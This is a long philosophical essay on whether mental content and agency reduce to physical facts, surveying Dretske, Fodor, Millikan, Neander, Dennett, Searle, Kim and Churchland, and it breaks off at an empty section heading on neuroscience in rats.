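Philosophers who took up the project again around 1980 wanted to complete a sentence of the form "a state is about flies if…" using only terms from the broad physical vocabulary. The completed sentence had to be true and explain something, but unlike the translations sought earlier, it did not have to express what anyone means by "about".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, those who explain content by biological function usually hold that being good at recognising what other people think doesn't make us experts on what thinking is, just as recognising water doesn't make us chemists. Someone can think that Mavis knows that today is Tuesday without thinking about the functions of her brain. So it is no objection to these theories that ordinary people have never heard of them.

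These theories have to allow for mistakes. If you see crumpled paper blowing down a street and take it for a cat, the paper has caused your state, but your state is about a cat. If a state were about whatever caused it, such errors would be impossible. The theories must also explain how a state can be about something that doesn't exist. One suggestion is that we build a concept like *unicorn* out of the concepts of horses and horns. Most of these theories therefore try to explain very simple states first, and the most familiar example in this literature is the state of a frog catching a fly.

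### What is the frog's state about?

Some cells in a frog's visual system fire when a small dark thing moves across its view, and the frog snaps at it. In a pond, the thing is usually a fly, but in a laboratory it may be a lead pellet, which the frog will swallow just as readily. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if its state is about flies or food, but not if its state is about small dark moving things.

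The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with information. In his 1981 theory, a signal carries the information that something is a fly only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is a fly is 1. Dretske made the requirement this strict because he wanted information to survive being passed along. Suppose a ringing doorbell made it 95 per cent certain that someone had pressed the button, and a pressed button made it 95 per cent certain that there was a visitor. The ringing might then make it only about 90 per cent certain that there was a visitor, and each further link could lower the probability more.

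If one in a hundred of the things that make the frog's cells fire is a pellet, the probability of a fly is only 0.99, so the firing does not carry the information that there is a fly. It carries only the information that there is something small, dark and moving, or that there is a fly *or* a pellet. That information expands to include anything else that sets off the cells, so the frog can never be wrong. Dretske answered that a state gets its content during a period of learning, when only the right things cause it, and that errors become possible afterwards. But the frog does not seem to have learned to snap at flies. Even in a creature that does learn, a pellet would have caused the state during the learning period if one had been present, so it is unclear why the state's content shouldn't include pellets.

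Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, tried to separate the causes a thought is about from those that trigger it by mistake by asking which depend on which. A horse on a dark night may make me think "cow". Horses can cause this thought only because cows do, so they would stop causing it if cows stopped, but cows would go on causing it if horses stopped. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*, and he proposed that a thought is about the things whose power to cause it doesn't depend on that of other things. Because the proposal concerns laws about what would cause what, he could also apply it to thoughts of unicorns, which unicorns might cause if they existed.

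On Fodor's account, the frog's state is about small dark moving things. If all flies turned white, they would no longer make the frog snap, but other small dark moving things still would. If small dark moving things no longer made it snap, neither would flies, because the frog detects flies as small dark moving things. Fodor accepted that the frog therefore makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

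A further difficulty is that, by the same reasoning, the frog's state might be about a pattern on its retina, since small dark things affect the frog only by casting that pattern. Fodor could reply that we recognise cows in endlessly many ways, by sight, by sound or by being told, and that no single pattern of stimulation is common to them all. This reply is much weaker for an animal with only one way of detecting its prey. The reply resembles Bennett's reason for doubting that a creature with one simple mechanism has thoughts about flies at all.

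Critics also asked what makes one causal connection depend on another. I mistake the horse for a cow because it looks to me the way I believe cows look. If the dependence exists because of my beliefs about cows, the account seems to face Chisholm's circle again. Fodor answered that his condition refers only to laws and dependence, and that it doesn't matter what explains them. This keeps intentional terms out of the condition but makes it less illuminating, because a reduction was supposed to show what being about cows consists in.

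### Biological function

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan started from what a state does for the animal. Her theory, first published in 1984, depends on a sense of "function" that involves no designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this approach to the philosopher Larry Wright's work in the 1970s. Wright held that something has the function of doing Z if doing Z is a result of its being there, and it is there *because* it does Z. Pumping blood is the heart's function, for example, because hearts pump blood and that is why animals have them.

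Wright's formula counts too many things as functions. Suppose a man grips a pole, and his grip lets an electric current run through him that stops him from letting go. His grip is there because it lets the current through, but nobody would call that its function. Later versions therefore define an organ's function as what natural selection, or something like it, favoured its ancestors for doing. An organ can then fail to perform its function. A diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can't secrete any. These theories try to explain error in thought as a similar kind of failure.

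Millikan determines what the frog's signal is about by looking at what the snapping and digesting mechanisms that respond to it require to work. In the past, these mechanisms fed frogs only when there was food where the signal directed the tongue. So on her account the signal is about food being there, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. Dretske's original theory and Fodor's did not count this as a mistake.

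Fodor objected that natural selection doesn't distinguish between these contents. Where frogs evolved, the frogs that snapped at flies were the same frogs that snapped at small dark moving things, so they left the same offspring. Millikan can answer that the frog's ancestors survived because the dark things were food, not because they were dark. But the same explanation involves flies, nourishment and the absence of poison, and it is hard to see which of these belongs in the content. Also, nothing in the frog's visual system responds to nourishment as such.

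A different objection concerns history. The blog post *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* retells a standard thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces something physically identical to a human being. Swampman has no ancestors, so nothing in him has a function in this sense, and his states are about nothing. Yet he would pick up an umbrella when the sky darkened. The intentional stance would predict his behavior as reliably and voluminously as anyone's, so he is a believer by Dennett's 1981 definition.

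Defenders of Millikan's theory can say that they are explaining what beliefs are, and that our reactions to impossible-sounding stories are poor evidence about that. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as biology. But if something can have beliefs in Dennett's sense without having them in Millikan's, then reducing Millikan's kind of belief doesn't automatically reduce Dennett's. Anyone who uses her theory to reduce the intentional stance needs a reason to think that the stance tracks selected functions, and its success with Swampman suggests that it does not.

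### Neander's version

Karen Neander's book *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) is the fullest recent statement of this programme. Her central claim, as Collier puts it in *Seeing Past Causes*, is that a non-conceptual state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being *caused* by F. Collier contrasts this with theories on which the state has the function of *covarying* with F, that is, occurring when F does.

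The difference matters for the frog. In the pond, the cells' firing covaries with the presence of food. But a fly sets off the cells by being small, dark and in motion, and would still do so if it had no food value. So a causal theory like Neander's supports the view that the cells represent small, dark, moving things. The theory also allows for error, because if damage to the frog's brain made the cells fire at something large and pale, they would be firing at something they don't have the function of responding to.

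This is an improvement, since it agrees with what the visual system detects and still allows for misrepresentation. But it applies to much less than Carnap wanted. Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander restricts it to low-level, non-conceptual cognition. The belief that it will rain is well outside that range, because it may arise from a dark sky, a forecast or an aching knee, and holding it requires the concept of rain.

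The problem about the frog also remains. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to solve it since Fodor raised it in 1990, and explains that it has contributed much to the impression that the whole project might fail. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan says that no available theory picks out contents as precise as those we assume mental states have.

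How much this matters depends on whose mental states we are discussing. There may be no fact about whether a frog's state is about flies, food or dark specks, and Dennett would expect as much, having said something similar about the thermostat. It would be much odder to say this of a person, who can tell you that she meant the fly and not the speck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that teleological theories generally explain only what a state refers to, not how it presents its object. They would therefore need a supplement to distinguish the belief that Jones is harmless from the belief that the Mad Strangler is harmless, and to explain why the woman's state is a *belief* that it will rain and not a hope, since a hope can have the same content.

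### Dennett's two-stage reduction

In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981), Dennett proposed a way to connect beliefs with brains that doesn't require a physical condition for each belief. First we would replace everyday talk about the mind with a precise theory of rational agents. Then we would explain how a brain can behave roughly as that theory predicts.

Dennett called the precise theory *intentional system theory*. It would state exact rules for predicting from the intentional stance, and would be closely related to decision theory and game theory. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in the 1980s, Stich (2011) explains the first stage through an analogy that Dennett drew with mathematics. Mathematicians had long had an informal idea of an "effective procedure", a method that one can carry out by following rules. The logician Alonzo Church proposed identifying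 it with a precisely defined notion, which turned out to be equivalent to what a Turing machine can compute. Nobody can prove that the two are the same, because the first is informal, but the proposal has been very useful. Dennett hoped to find similarly precise counterparts for the everyday notions of belief and desire.

The fit is looser than in Church's case. Stich points out that Dennett thinks our everyday notions are messy and perhaps incoherent, and wants to keep only the parts worth caring about. So where the new theory departs from ordinary usage, Dennett can call the change an improvement. This protects the first stage from many counterexamples, but also makes it harder to say when the reduction would have failed.

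The second stage belongs to what Dennett called *sub-personal cognitive psychology*, the study of how the brain's parts are organised. An intentional description doesn't specify this organisation. Dennett imagined a woman, Mary, and two robots that act as she does. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes that closely match Mary's. The other, Sally, produces the same actions by a quite different method. We can predict all three by attributing the same beliefs to them. Dennett therefore didn't expect each belief to correspond to one kind of physical state, or even to one kind of program.

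In a short course note, *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennet's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, Hoffman (2003) complains that Dennett gives no practical guidance on how to carry out either stage. The complaint is fair, particularly about the second stage. Dennett regards the brain as a "syntactical device", which responds to the form of its signals and not to their meaning. Such a device can only approximate the behaviour of a rational agent, using whatever tricks happen to work, and someone would have to find out what those tricks are.

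Even if neuroscientists found them all, Chisholm's circle would remain, because intentional system theory uses the terms "belief" and "desire" throughout. Dennett had already said in 1971 that the circularity "is no accident", since we can work out what a creature believes only along with what it wants. He also warned against trying to escape the circle by talking about information instead of belief. A sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses the information in it only in a very weak sense. To predict what he will do, we need to know what information he can use, and Dennett thought this notion was as intentional as belief.

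Dennett anchors the circle in what a creature needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. The second stage would then explain why the predictions succeed. This would account for beliefs without translating sentences about them, which is less than Carnap claimed but more than Quine thought possible.

### Would success make the intentional stance redundant?

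The blogger who raised the problem about the lectern assumed that if physical facts ground agency, the intentional stance collapses into the physical stance. But a property can reduce to something else and remain both real and useful. Temperature is the standard case. In an ideal gas, the average kinetic energy of a molecule moving from place to place is

*E = (3/2)kT*,

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a warm room temperature, this comes to about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists didn't conclude from this equation that gases have no temperature, and an engineer who wants to know whether a boiler is too hot has no reason to start tracking molecules.

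The reduction did rule out the view that heat is a separate fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones. A successful reduction of belief would similarly rule out the view that beliefs are something over and above physical processes, but we might still need the concept of belief. Even Carnap's thesis, the strongest considered here, doesn't make psychology redundant. He said that psychologists could go on using their own terms. He also left open whether psychological laws follow from those of inorganic physics, which he treated as a separate question from whether psychological concepts can be defined in physical terms.

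The comparison with temperature makes the reductionist's position look stronger than it is, because physicists have an equation that gives the temperature of an ideal gas from the energy of its molecules, and nobody has one for belief. But suppose someone found one, and could work out from a woman's brain, surroundings and history that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. To predict that she will take her umbrella, we would still have to work out what it makes sense to do given that belief and desire. We could instead calculate her body's movements from the physical facts, as Nozick's Martians do, but we could already do that, in principle, without any reduction. The reduction would add an explanation of how something made only of physical parts can have the beliefs and desires from which the easier prediction starts.

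## Could intentional states be real but irreducible?

Repeated failures to define belief in physical terms might lead someone to conclude that no such definition exists. On this view, beliefs are real but don't consist in anything else. They are a further fact about a person, which a physical description leaves out. Repeated failure is only weak support for this view, so its defenders have looked for reasons why no physical definition *could* succeed.

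### Irreducible concepts and irreducible properties

Physics has no term for hurricanes. No two hurricanes contain the same molecules in the same arrangement, and no sentence about particles means the same as "a hurricane is coming". But each hurricane consists entirely of moving air and water, so a full description of that motion would leave out no part of the hurricane. The concept of a hurricane can't be reduced to the concepts of physics, but no one concludes from this that hurricanes are partly non-physical.

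A property dualist about belief makes the much stronger claim that a full physical account of a person's brain, surroundings and history would omit a property the person has, and that restating the same facts in a different vocabulary would not add it.

The circle that Chisholm found in definitions of belief shows at most that the concept of belief is irreducible. The same is true of either of Quine's two conclusions. Establishing property dualism requires an argument about beliefs themselves.

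### Searle's intrinsic intentionality

The American philosopher John Searle holds that minds have intentionality of their own, while words, maps and machines get theirs from minds. A street sign is about a street because people use it that way. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle grounds the meaning of language in a biologically more basic intentionality in the mind or brain, which he calls intrinsic.

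Searle's best-known argument appears in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the symbols he receives are a story and questions about it. The ones he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

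Many people reply that the man is only part of a system and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and work outdoors. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand, so the system can't either. This doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A house can contain a piano without being a musical instrument. Searle is more convincing when he says that his opponents have given no reason, apart from the good answers, to believe that anything in the story understands Chinese. But for Dennett, good answers over a wide enough range are the reason, so the story mostly reveals an existing disagreement.

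Dennett rejects the distinction between intrinsic and borrowed intentionality. He describes a drinks machine, built in the United States, that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. The owner ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and metal. The machine still goes into the same physical state, but the state is now correct when a quarter-balboa causes it and a mistake when an American quarter does. Everyone agrees that what the machine's state means depends on how people use the machine. Dennett thinks that human thoughts are no different, except that natural selection takes the place of the owner.

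Dennett imagines that you want to live to see the twenty-fifth century and build a robot to guard your sleeping body until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, form alliances and make its own plans. By Searle's standard, the intentionality of all its apparent thoughts would be borrowed from your purposes. But Dennett says that our bodies came about as survival machines for our genes, and that our intentionality must therefore be borrowed too.

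*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that Dennett fails to show that the contents of thoughts are borrowed. One difficulty is that "borrowed" seems to change its meaning between the robot and the genes. The street sign borrows its meaning from people who already have thoughts about streets. Genes have no thoughts, and Dennett stresses that natural selection has no foresight. If our intentionality comes from a process without intentionality, that process has produced it from something non-intentional, which is what a reductionist hoped to explain.

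Even if Searle is right about machines, intentionality could still be reducible. Fodor agreed with him that artefacts have only borrowed intentionality, but tried to explain the original kind in terms of causal laws. A crystal has its shape whether or not anyone looks at it, and that shape consists in the arrangement of its atoms. Similarly, a person could have a belief whether or not anyone interprets them as having it, and that belief could still consist in something physical.

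Searle rejects the dualist's conclusion. In *Why I am not a property dualist* (2008), he says that neurons cause mental states and that these states are higher-level features of the brain, much as the behaviour of molecules causes a table to be solid. But solidity is a model case of reduction, so it is an odd comparison for someone who denies that the mental reduces. According to *Searle on consciousness and dualism*, Searle explains the irreducibility of consciousness as a trivial result of how we define our terms. The same paper objects that he has changed what philosophers mean by "reduction", and that in the ordinary sense he is a reductionist. Sepetyi, in *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid*, argues that Searle's view leads instead to a dualism in which mental properties have no effects. The comparison with solidity can't answer both critics, because if intentionality is like solidity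 it reduces, and if it isn't, Searle hasn't said how his view differs from property dualism.

### Does aboutness come from conscious experience?

A different argument for irreducibility starts from what it is like to have a thought. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* describes the programme behind it, whose advocates include the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson. The programme builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's observation that an experience feels a certain way to the person having it. If you seem to see a red ball in front of you, that experience settles what the world would have to be like for the experience to be accurate. So the experience has content because of what it is like. Horgan and Tienson extend this from perception to thought, and hold that all other mental content rests on content of this kind.

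Quine argued that a linguist could not tell from anyone's behaviour whether "gavagai" meant "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Horgan and Tienson reply that thinking of a rabbit is a different experience from thinking of a collection of undetached rabbit parts, and that each of us knows from our own case which experience we are having. If they are right, what a person means can be definite even if the outward facts don't settle it.

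Another philosopher in this tradition, Angela Mendelovici, argues that physical accounts often assign the wrong content to intentional states. When we see a blue cup, our visual system responds to the way the cup's surface reflects light of different wavelengths. But the cup looks simply blue to us, not as though it has a complicated pattern of reflectance. If a state were about whatever it responds to, our experience would be about reflectance, and nothing in the experience suggests this. A defender of causal theories can answer that we see reflectance without seeing it *as* reflectance, just as people drank H₂O without thinking of it as H₂O. That answer is reasonable, but it needs an account of how a state presents its object, which defenders of these theories have found hard to give.

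Most beliefs aren't experiences, which is a problem for the view that all aboutness is based on experience. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Uriah Kriegel argues that unconscious states have content only because an ideal interpreter would ascribe it to them, which brings his account of such beliefs close to Dennett's. Mendelovici holds that the experience of thinking has rather thin content, and that the rest comes from what we are disposed to ascribe to ourselves. Both proposals keep the thesis by giving up the claim that ordinary beliefs have content in the same way as experiences. The intentional stance uses these ordinary beliefs to predict what people do.

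Reference is also a problem. Someone on Twin Earth could have exactly your experience of thinking about water, though what she drinks isn't water. Horgan and Tienson therefore say that experience fixes one kind of content, and that causal connections must be added to settle which liquid a thought is about. This requires a causal account of reference, which faces some of the difficulties about frogs and flies.

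If they can solve all this, aboutness is irreducible only if conscious experience is. Some philosophers, such as Michael Tye, think instead that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, which in turn depends on physical relations to the world. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes why many people nevertheless expect consciousness to resist reduction. Physical science formed its picture of the external world by treating appearances as part of the mind, which left no obvious place for minds in that picture. That may be a good reason for dualism about experience, but it is an argument about consciousness, and it applies to intentionality only if intentionality depends on consciousness.

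### Can physics tell anyone what to believe?

A woman believes that the library is shut on Tuesdays and that today is Tuesday. She ought to conclude that the library is shut today, or else give up one of those beliefs. We might be able to predict from a physical description of her brain whether she will do either, but the description would not show that she is making a mistake if she does neither. If being subject to this sort of "ought" is part of having a belief, then a physical description omits part of what a belief is.

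Turner's *A Principle of Intentionality* (2017) gives a plain version of this argument. Turner says that causal explanations describe how things go but provide no objective basis for preferring true beliefs to false ones. He infers that psychology needs a separate principle, built on an objective standard of wisdom. But he also expects models of the mind and of the brain to converge on the same predictions of behavior but explain it differently. That sounds more like two sets of concepts than two sets of properties.

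The answer depends on whether the "ought" is part of belief. Dennett tells us to give a creature the beliefs it ought to have, which suggests that it is. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, deny that anyone has shown this. They consider Dennett's reasons for holding that we must represent a creature's beliefs as mostly true and represent it as believing whatever follows from them.

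Dennett had defended the requirement of truth by saying that a capacity for belief would have no survival value unless it were a capacity to believe truths. Fodor and Lepore reply that what natural selection favoured is a matter of fact. If it favoured true beliefs, then our beliefs happen to be mostly true, but this does not show that beliefs *must* be. They joke that if it did, philosophers could refute scepticism by consulting the fossil record.

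Fodor and Lepore argue that even if the meaning of "belief" guarantees that a creature's beliefs are mostly true, we learn nothing about intentionality from that guarantee. They imagine *shmeliefs*, which have the same effects and truth conditions as beliefs, but the meaning of "shmelief" doesn't guarantee that most of them are true. If most of what we think turned out to be false, we would have shmeliefs instead of beliefs, and they would still be about things.

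Dennett defended the requirement about consequences by arguing that unless we assume a creature believes what follows from its beliefs, we can't rule out that it will do something utterly stupid, and so can't predict it at all. Fodor and Lepore answer that predictions would still be useful if creatures drew the obvious conclusion only 87 per cent of the time. We also predict stupidity quite successfully. If a chess player always falls for a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once), we can set one up without knowing what is wrong with his planning. We can also predict that the Moon will look larger to a friend when it is near the horizon, although psychologists aren't sure whether any reasoning lies behind the illusion. In general, if there is a law that state A leads to state B, anyone who knows that a creature is in A can predict B, whether or not the step is rational.

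Fodor and Lepore's example of the newspaper boy is less convincing. They reason that tomorrow's paper will arrive because the boy intends to bring it and people reliably do what they intend. This works for a boy with a record of deliveries. But Dennett is most impressed by predictions about situations nobody has seen before, such as what the boy will do if he finds the road flooded. To predict that, we seem to have to ask what it would make sense for him to do. Fodor and Lepore have shown that some predictions don't need an assumption of rationality, but it is doubtful whether they have shown this for predictions about new situations.

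Physical descriptions may not need to capture what a person ought to do. Even if we predict a person's behavior by asking what they ought to do, we are predicting what they *will* do. A physicist can predict that a soap bubble will take the shape with the least surface area without supposing that it ought to. Similarly, it could simply be a fact about people that they mostly do what is rational.

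A thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a room at 25 is inaccurate, and we can tell just by comparing the reading with the room's temperature. Once we know what a belief is about, we can tell that it is false in the same way. Someone could still object that a false belief is defective in a way that a bubble of the wrong shape isn't, because the believer ought to care about the error. But that is a question about norms, and if no physical description yields an "ought", that is a problem for promises and parking regulations as much as for beliefs.

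Fodor and Lepore's account of prediction doesn't imply that belief is reducible. They point out that Brentano's thesis, as later philosophers understood it, allows for laws about intentional states and implies only that any such laws are irreducible. A dualist could accept their account unchanged.

### Determination by laws of nature

If being an agent is a property over and above the physical ones, a dualist seems to have trouble explaining how physical facts could determine that the woman has it and the lectern doesn't.

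They could do it with the help of laws. Electric charge and the electric field around it give an idea of how this might work. At a distance *r* from a small charge *q* at rest, with no other charges about, the strength of the field is

*E = Kq/r²*,

where *K* is about 9 × 10⁹ in standard units. For a charge of one billionth of a coulomb, this gives 9 newtons per coulomb at one metre and 2.25 at two metres. Physicists treat the field as something real in addition to the charge, yet the charge settles what the field is at every point. But it does so only because of the law. If the field fell off with the cube of the distance, the same charge would produce a field of about 1.1 at two metres.

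A property dualist can say the same about agency. All the physical facts, together with the laws linking physical properties to intentional ones, guarantee the facts about which things are agents, but the physical facts alone do not. Two physically identical women with identical surroundings and histories are either both agents or both not in any world with our laws. In a world with different linking laws, an exact physical duplicate of the woman might have no beliefs at all.

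So a dualist can accept that there is no difference in agency without a physical difference, if this means only that the laws of nature permit none. The dualist also avoids the blogger's contradiction. A complete physical account of the woman includes every particle and force but omits her agency and the linking laws, which aren't physical facts on this view.

Searle comes close to this position when he says it is an empirical fact that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. David Chalmers has proposed fundamental laws of this kind for consciousness, but such laws are harder to accept for belief. The earlier argument that physical facts determine agency relied on Dennett's definition of a believer. The woman's duplicate without beliefs would move exactly as she does, so the intentional stance would work just as well on the duplicate. The dualist must therefore reject Dennett's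 definition and say what more there is to having beliefs. A philosopher who bases aboutness on experience can do this, but one who relies only on the failure of definitions cannot.

It is also hard to say what laws linking physical states to intentional states would look like. People, and perhaps robots and creatures from other planets, could believe that it will rain while having very different insides. A law for this belief would have to list all the physical states that produce it, and no law of physics looks like Dennett's endless list. (Davidson thought that each mental event is a physical event, but denied that strict laws connect the mental and the physical.) If all these believers share some pattern of causes and effects, the law could be stated in terms of that pattern alone. But then a description in the broad physical vocabulary would fit all and only those who believe it will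 rain. A reductionist would say that the pattern *is* the belief, and the dualist would have to explain what she gains by adding a further property and a law to produce it.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The Korean-American philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that the added property would have no work to do. Suppose a woman at an auction decides to raise her arm, and a moment later it goes up. Kim's argument can be put as five claims that cannot all be true:

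1. Her decision caused her arm to rise, and did so *because* it was a decision to raise her arm.
2. Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so some pattern of firing in her brain was enough to make her arm rise.
3. Being a decision to raise one's arm is neither a physical property nor reducible to one.
4. If one cause is sufficient for an event, nothing distinct from it also causes that event, unless the event has two independent causes.
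5. The rising of her arm did not have two independent causes, as a man's death does when two assassins shoot him at the same moment.

The second claim implies that the firing was sufficient for the arm to rise. The third implies that what makes the event a decision is distinct from its physical properties. The last two claims then mean that what makes it a decision plays no part in raising the arm, which contradicts the first claim.

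The word "because" in the first claim matters. Dretske, whom Lalor (1997) quotes in *It Is What You Think*, remarks that a brick that breaks a window may come from Hoboken, but its coming from Hoboken has nothing to do with why the window broke. Someone who says that the decision is the firing in the woman's brain has shown that the decision caused the movement, but not that its being a decision mattered. Fodor called the fear that it doesn't matter "epiphobia", after epiphenomenalism, the view that mental properties have physical causes but no physical effects.

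Kim kept the first claim and gave up the third, at least for states such as beliefs and intentions. He thought we could reduce these states by describing their typical causes and effects. He was less hopeful about reducing the felt quality of experience. Anyone who wants to keep intentional properties irreducible has to give up a different claim.

### What do the replies cost?

A dualist could deny that the arm's rising had a sufficient physical cause. The bidder's decision would then help cause the movement in a way that no physicist could predict from the state of her brain. This preserves the decision's causal power, but it means that the physical stance fails for people even in principle, and Nozick's Martians would predict the auction wrongly. Nobody has found a point in the nervous system where physical causes are insufficient in this way.

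Someone who thinks intentional states are real but irreducible could instead accept epiphenomenalism, the view that these states have no physical effects. The intentional stance would still make correct predictions, because laws would link decisions to the neural firing that moves the arm. Decisions would then be like a falling barometer, which is a reliable sign of a storm but doesn't cause it. But then nobody would ever raise her arm because she decided to, and few people can believe that about themselves for long.

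Lalor discusses several philosophers who try to give meaning a role without claiming that it directly causes anything. Dretske thinks meaning explains why a type of state came to be connected to a type of movement. An animal's alarm state makes it run because, in its past or its ancestors' past, that state went with danger. The state's meaning explains how the animal came to be wired this way, although neurons cause the movement on each occasion. Colin Allen makes a related point about money. A shop will take a good forgery as readily as a real $20 bill because they look the same. But if most bills were forgeries, shops wouldn't accept any of them, so the genuineness of most bills helps to explain why shops accept each one.

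Both suggestions seem true, but neither restores the first claim, because they explain why decisions generally lead to movements, while Kim asked about a particular decision and the movement of a particular arm. Lalor thinks that Dretske, Allen and Dennett all concede too much by supposing that the causal powers of a mental state depend only on what is in the head. His example is Thrifty Theo, who wants charcoal briquets for his grill. Theo doesn't know what briquets are made of, but he can use the phone book to find a dealer who does. If people in his community used the word "briquets" for something else, he would have a different desire and come home with a different product. So the state that explains his coming home with *briquets* involves the phone book and the dealer as well as his brain.

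Lalor's account explains shopping well, but it changes the effect we want to explain from a movement of Theo's body to his success in getting briquets. Someone can accept the account and still ask why Theo's hand moved towards the phone book. In any case, it doesn't help the dualist much, since Lalor insists that all the causes are physical and disagrees only about how many of them are inside Theo.

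Many philosophers now favour a reply that rejects the fourth claim on the grounds that a cause is something that makes a *difference* to whether the effect happens. The effect would occur if the cause did, and would not occur if the cause didn't. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. It would not have pecked if the triangle had not been red, so the triangle's being red made the difference.

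The woman's decision is like the triangle's being red. If that exact pattern of neurons hadn't fired, she would probably have made the same decision through a slightly different pattern and still raised her arm. If she hadn't decided to raise her arm, it would have stayed down. So the decision made the difference, and the exact pattern of firing, though sufficient, did not. Dennett takes a similar view in a note that Balderas Rosas (2014) quotes in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*. He says that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of beliefs and desires has found a causal power, because the pattern is a difference in the world that makes a later difference. He adds that we can test this by varying one thing at a time.

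This reply also has problems. Something physical still moved the arm, so a person who thinks of causing as pushing and pulling will feel that the question has been dodged. More importantly, the reply works much better for some views of the decision than for others. If the decision is nothing over and above the brain states that could realise it, then removing it means removing all of those states, and the arm stays down. For a property dualist, the decision is a further property that the brain produces according to laws of nature. It resembles the shadow of a hand that rings a doorbell. Without the shadow, there would probably have been no hand and no ring, but the shadow didn't ring the bell. To test whether the dualist's property makes a difference by itself, we would have to remove it and leave the brain unchanged. If physical causes are sufficient, the arm would still go up.

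The difference-making reply therefore preserves the causal role of intentional *concepts* that don't reduce to physics, such as "decision", just as it would for "hurricane", but it does little to show that irreducible properties have a causal role.

### Is Dennett a dualist without knowing it?

Dennett says that the intentional stance lets us find regularities we can capture only in intentional terms, and he refuses to identify thoughts with brain processes. Some therefore suspect that he is secretly a dualist. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett (not the Bennett of the unity condition) and the philosopher Peter Hacker make a similar charge against cognitive neuroscience in general. They think that scientists who say the brain thinks or decides have replaced Descartes's soul with the brain but kept the rest of his view.

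Balderas Rosas turns the charge into a dilemma for Dennett. Dennett explains a person's abilities by dividing the work among parts he describes in intentional terms, as if they were little people, and then dividing those into stupider parts until a simple mechanism could do the job. He then switches to mechanical terms. If the two sets of terms stand for two kinds of property, he has moved from mind to matter without explaining how, which makes him a dualist. If he never drops the intentional terms, he has an infinite regress in which each mind is explained by smaller minds.

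She answers that intentional terms describe how a whole system behaves in its surroundings, while mechanical terms describe the jobs of its parts, so the change of terms doesn't mark a boundary between two kinds of thing. She borrows an example from Dennett, in which a designer says that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". None of the program's rules mentions this. The habit results from many rules working together, and the designer's remark is true, but nobody would look for an extra ingredient in the machine to make it true. Dennett won't identify thoughts with brain processes because he doesn't think of the mind as a *thing* that could be identical with another thing, or distinct from it.

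This shows that Dennett is not a property dualist. His definition of a believer supports the same conclusion, since it rules out a duplicate that behaves exactly as we do but has no beliefs. He does think that intentional concepts are irreducible, but so are the concepts of meteorology. To show that he is a property dualist, a critic would have to show that beliefs differ from hurricanes because someone could describe everything a person and her parts do and still leave out her beliefs.

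## Could it be that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs?

The reductionist and the property dualist disagree about what beliefs are, but both assume that people have them. Eliminative materialists deny that people have beliefs at all. The philosopher William Lycan describes their view as materialism plus the claim that no creature has ever had a belief, desire, intention, hope or wish. If that is right, neither the woman nor the lectern is an agent, so there is no difference in agency for physical facts to explain. Lycan adds that nobody accepts the view without qualification, and that its defenders offer it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

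### Belief as a failed theory

The Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland made the best-known case for eliminativism in 1981. He began by treating everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory. DeLancey explains in *Churchland's Eliminativism* that people predict one another's actions by referring to beliefs, desires and fears, and assume that these are connected to each other and to behaviour in lawlike ways. This makes everyday talk of beliefs and desires a theory, which means it could be false.

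According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that our conception of the mind is a theory, though he thought it was correct. Then in 1963 Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher of science, suggested that this theory might be radically false. He thought that everyday mental concepts are essentially concepts of something non-physical, so almost any form of materialism would undermine them.

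Churchland argued that the theory is a poor one. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg (2022) restates the case in *How to be an Eliminativist*. He grants that we are very good at predicting what a few people near us will do in the next few minutes, far better than any other method allows. But our predictions get worse with more people, more distant people, or longer periods. Rosenberg says that neither the range nor the precision has improved in thousands of years, and that economists have not made the theory more precise by turning it into a formal account of rational choice.

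Folk psychology's lack of progress is weak evidence that there are no beliefs. For thousands of years, cooks predicted what would happen to a pot left on the fire without their predictions becoming more precise, yet the pots existed. Chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly release, because they had found a better explanation of burning. Churchland's view remains a forecast about science until someone can predict who is coming to Mrs Gardner's dinner without the intentional stance and without a Martian's powers of calculation.

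### What neuroscientists found in rats

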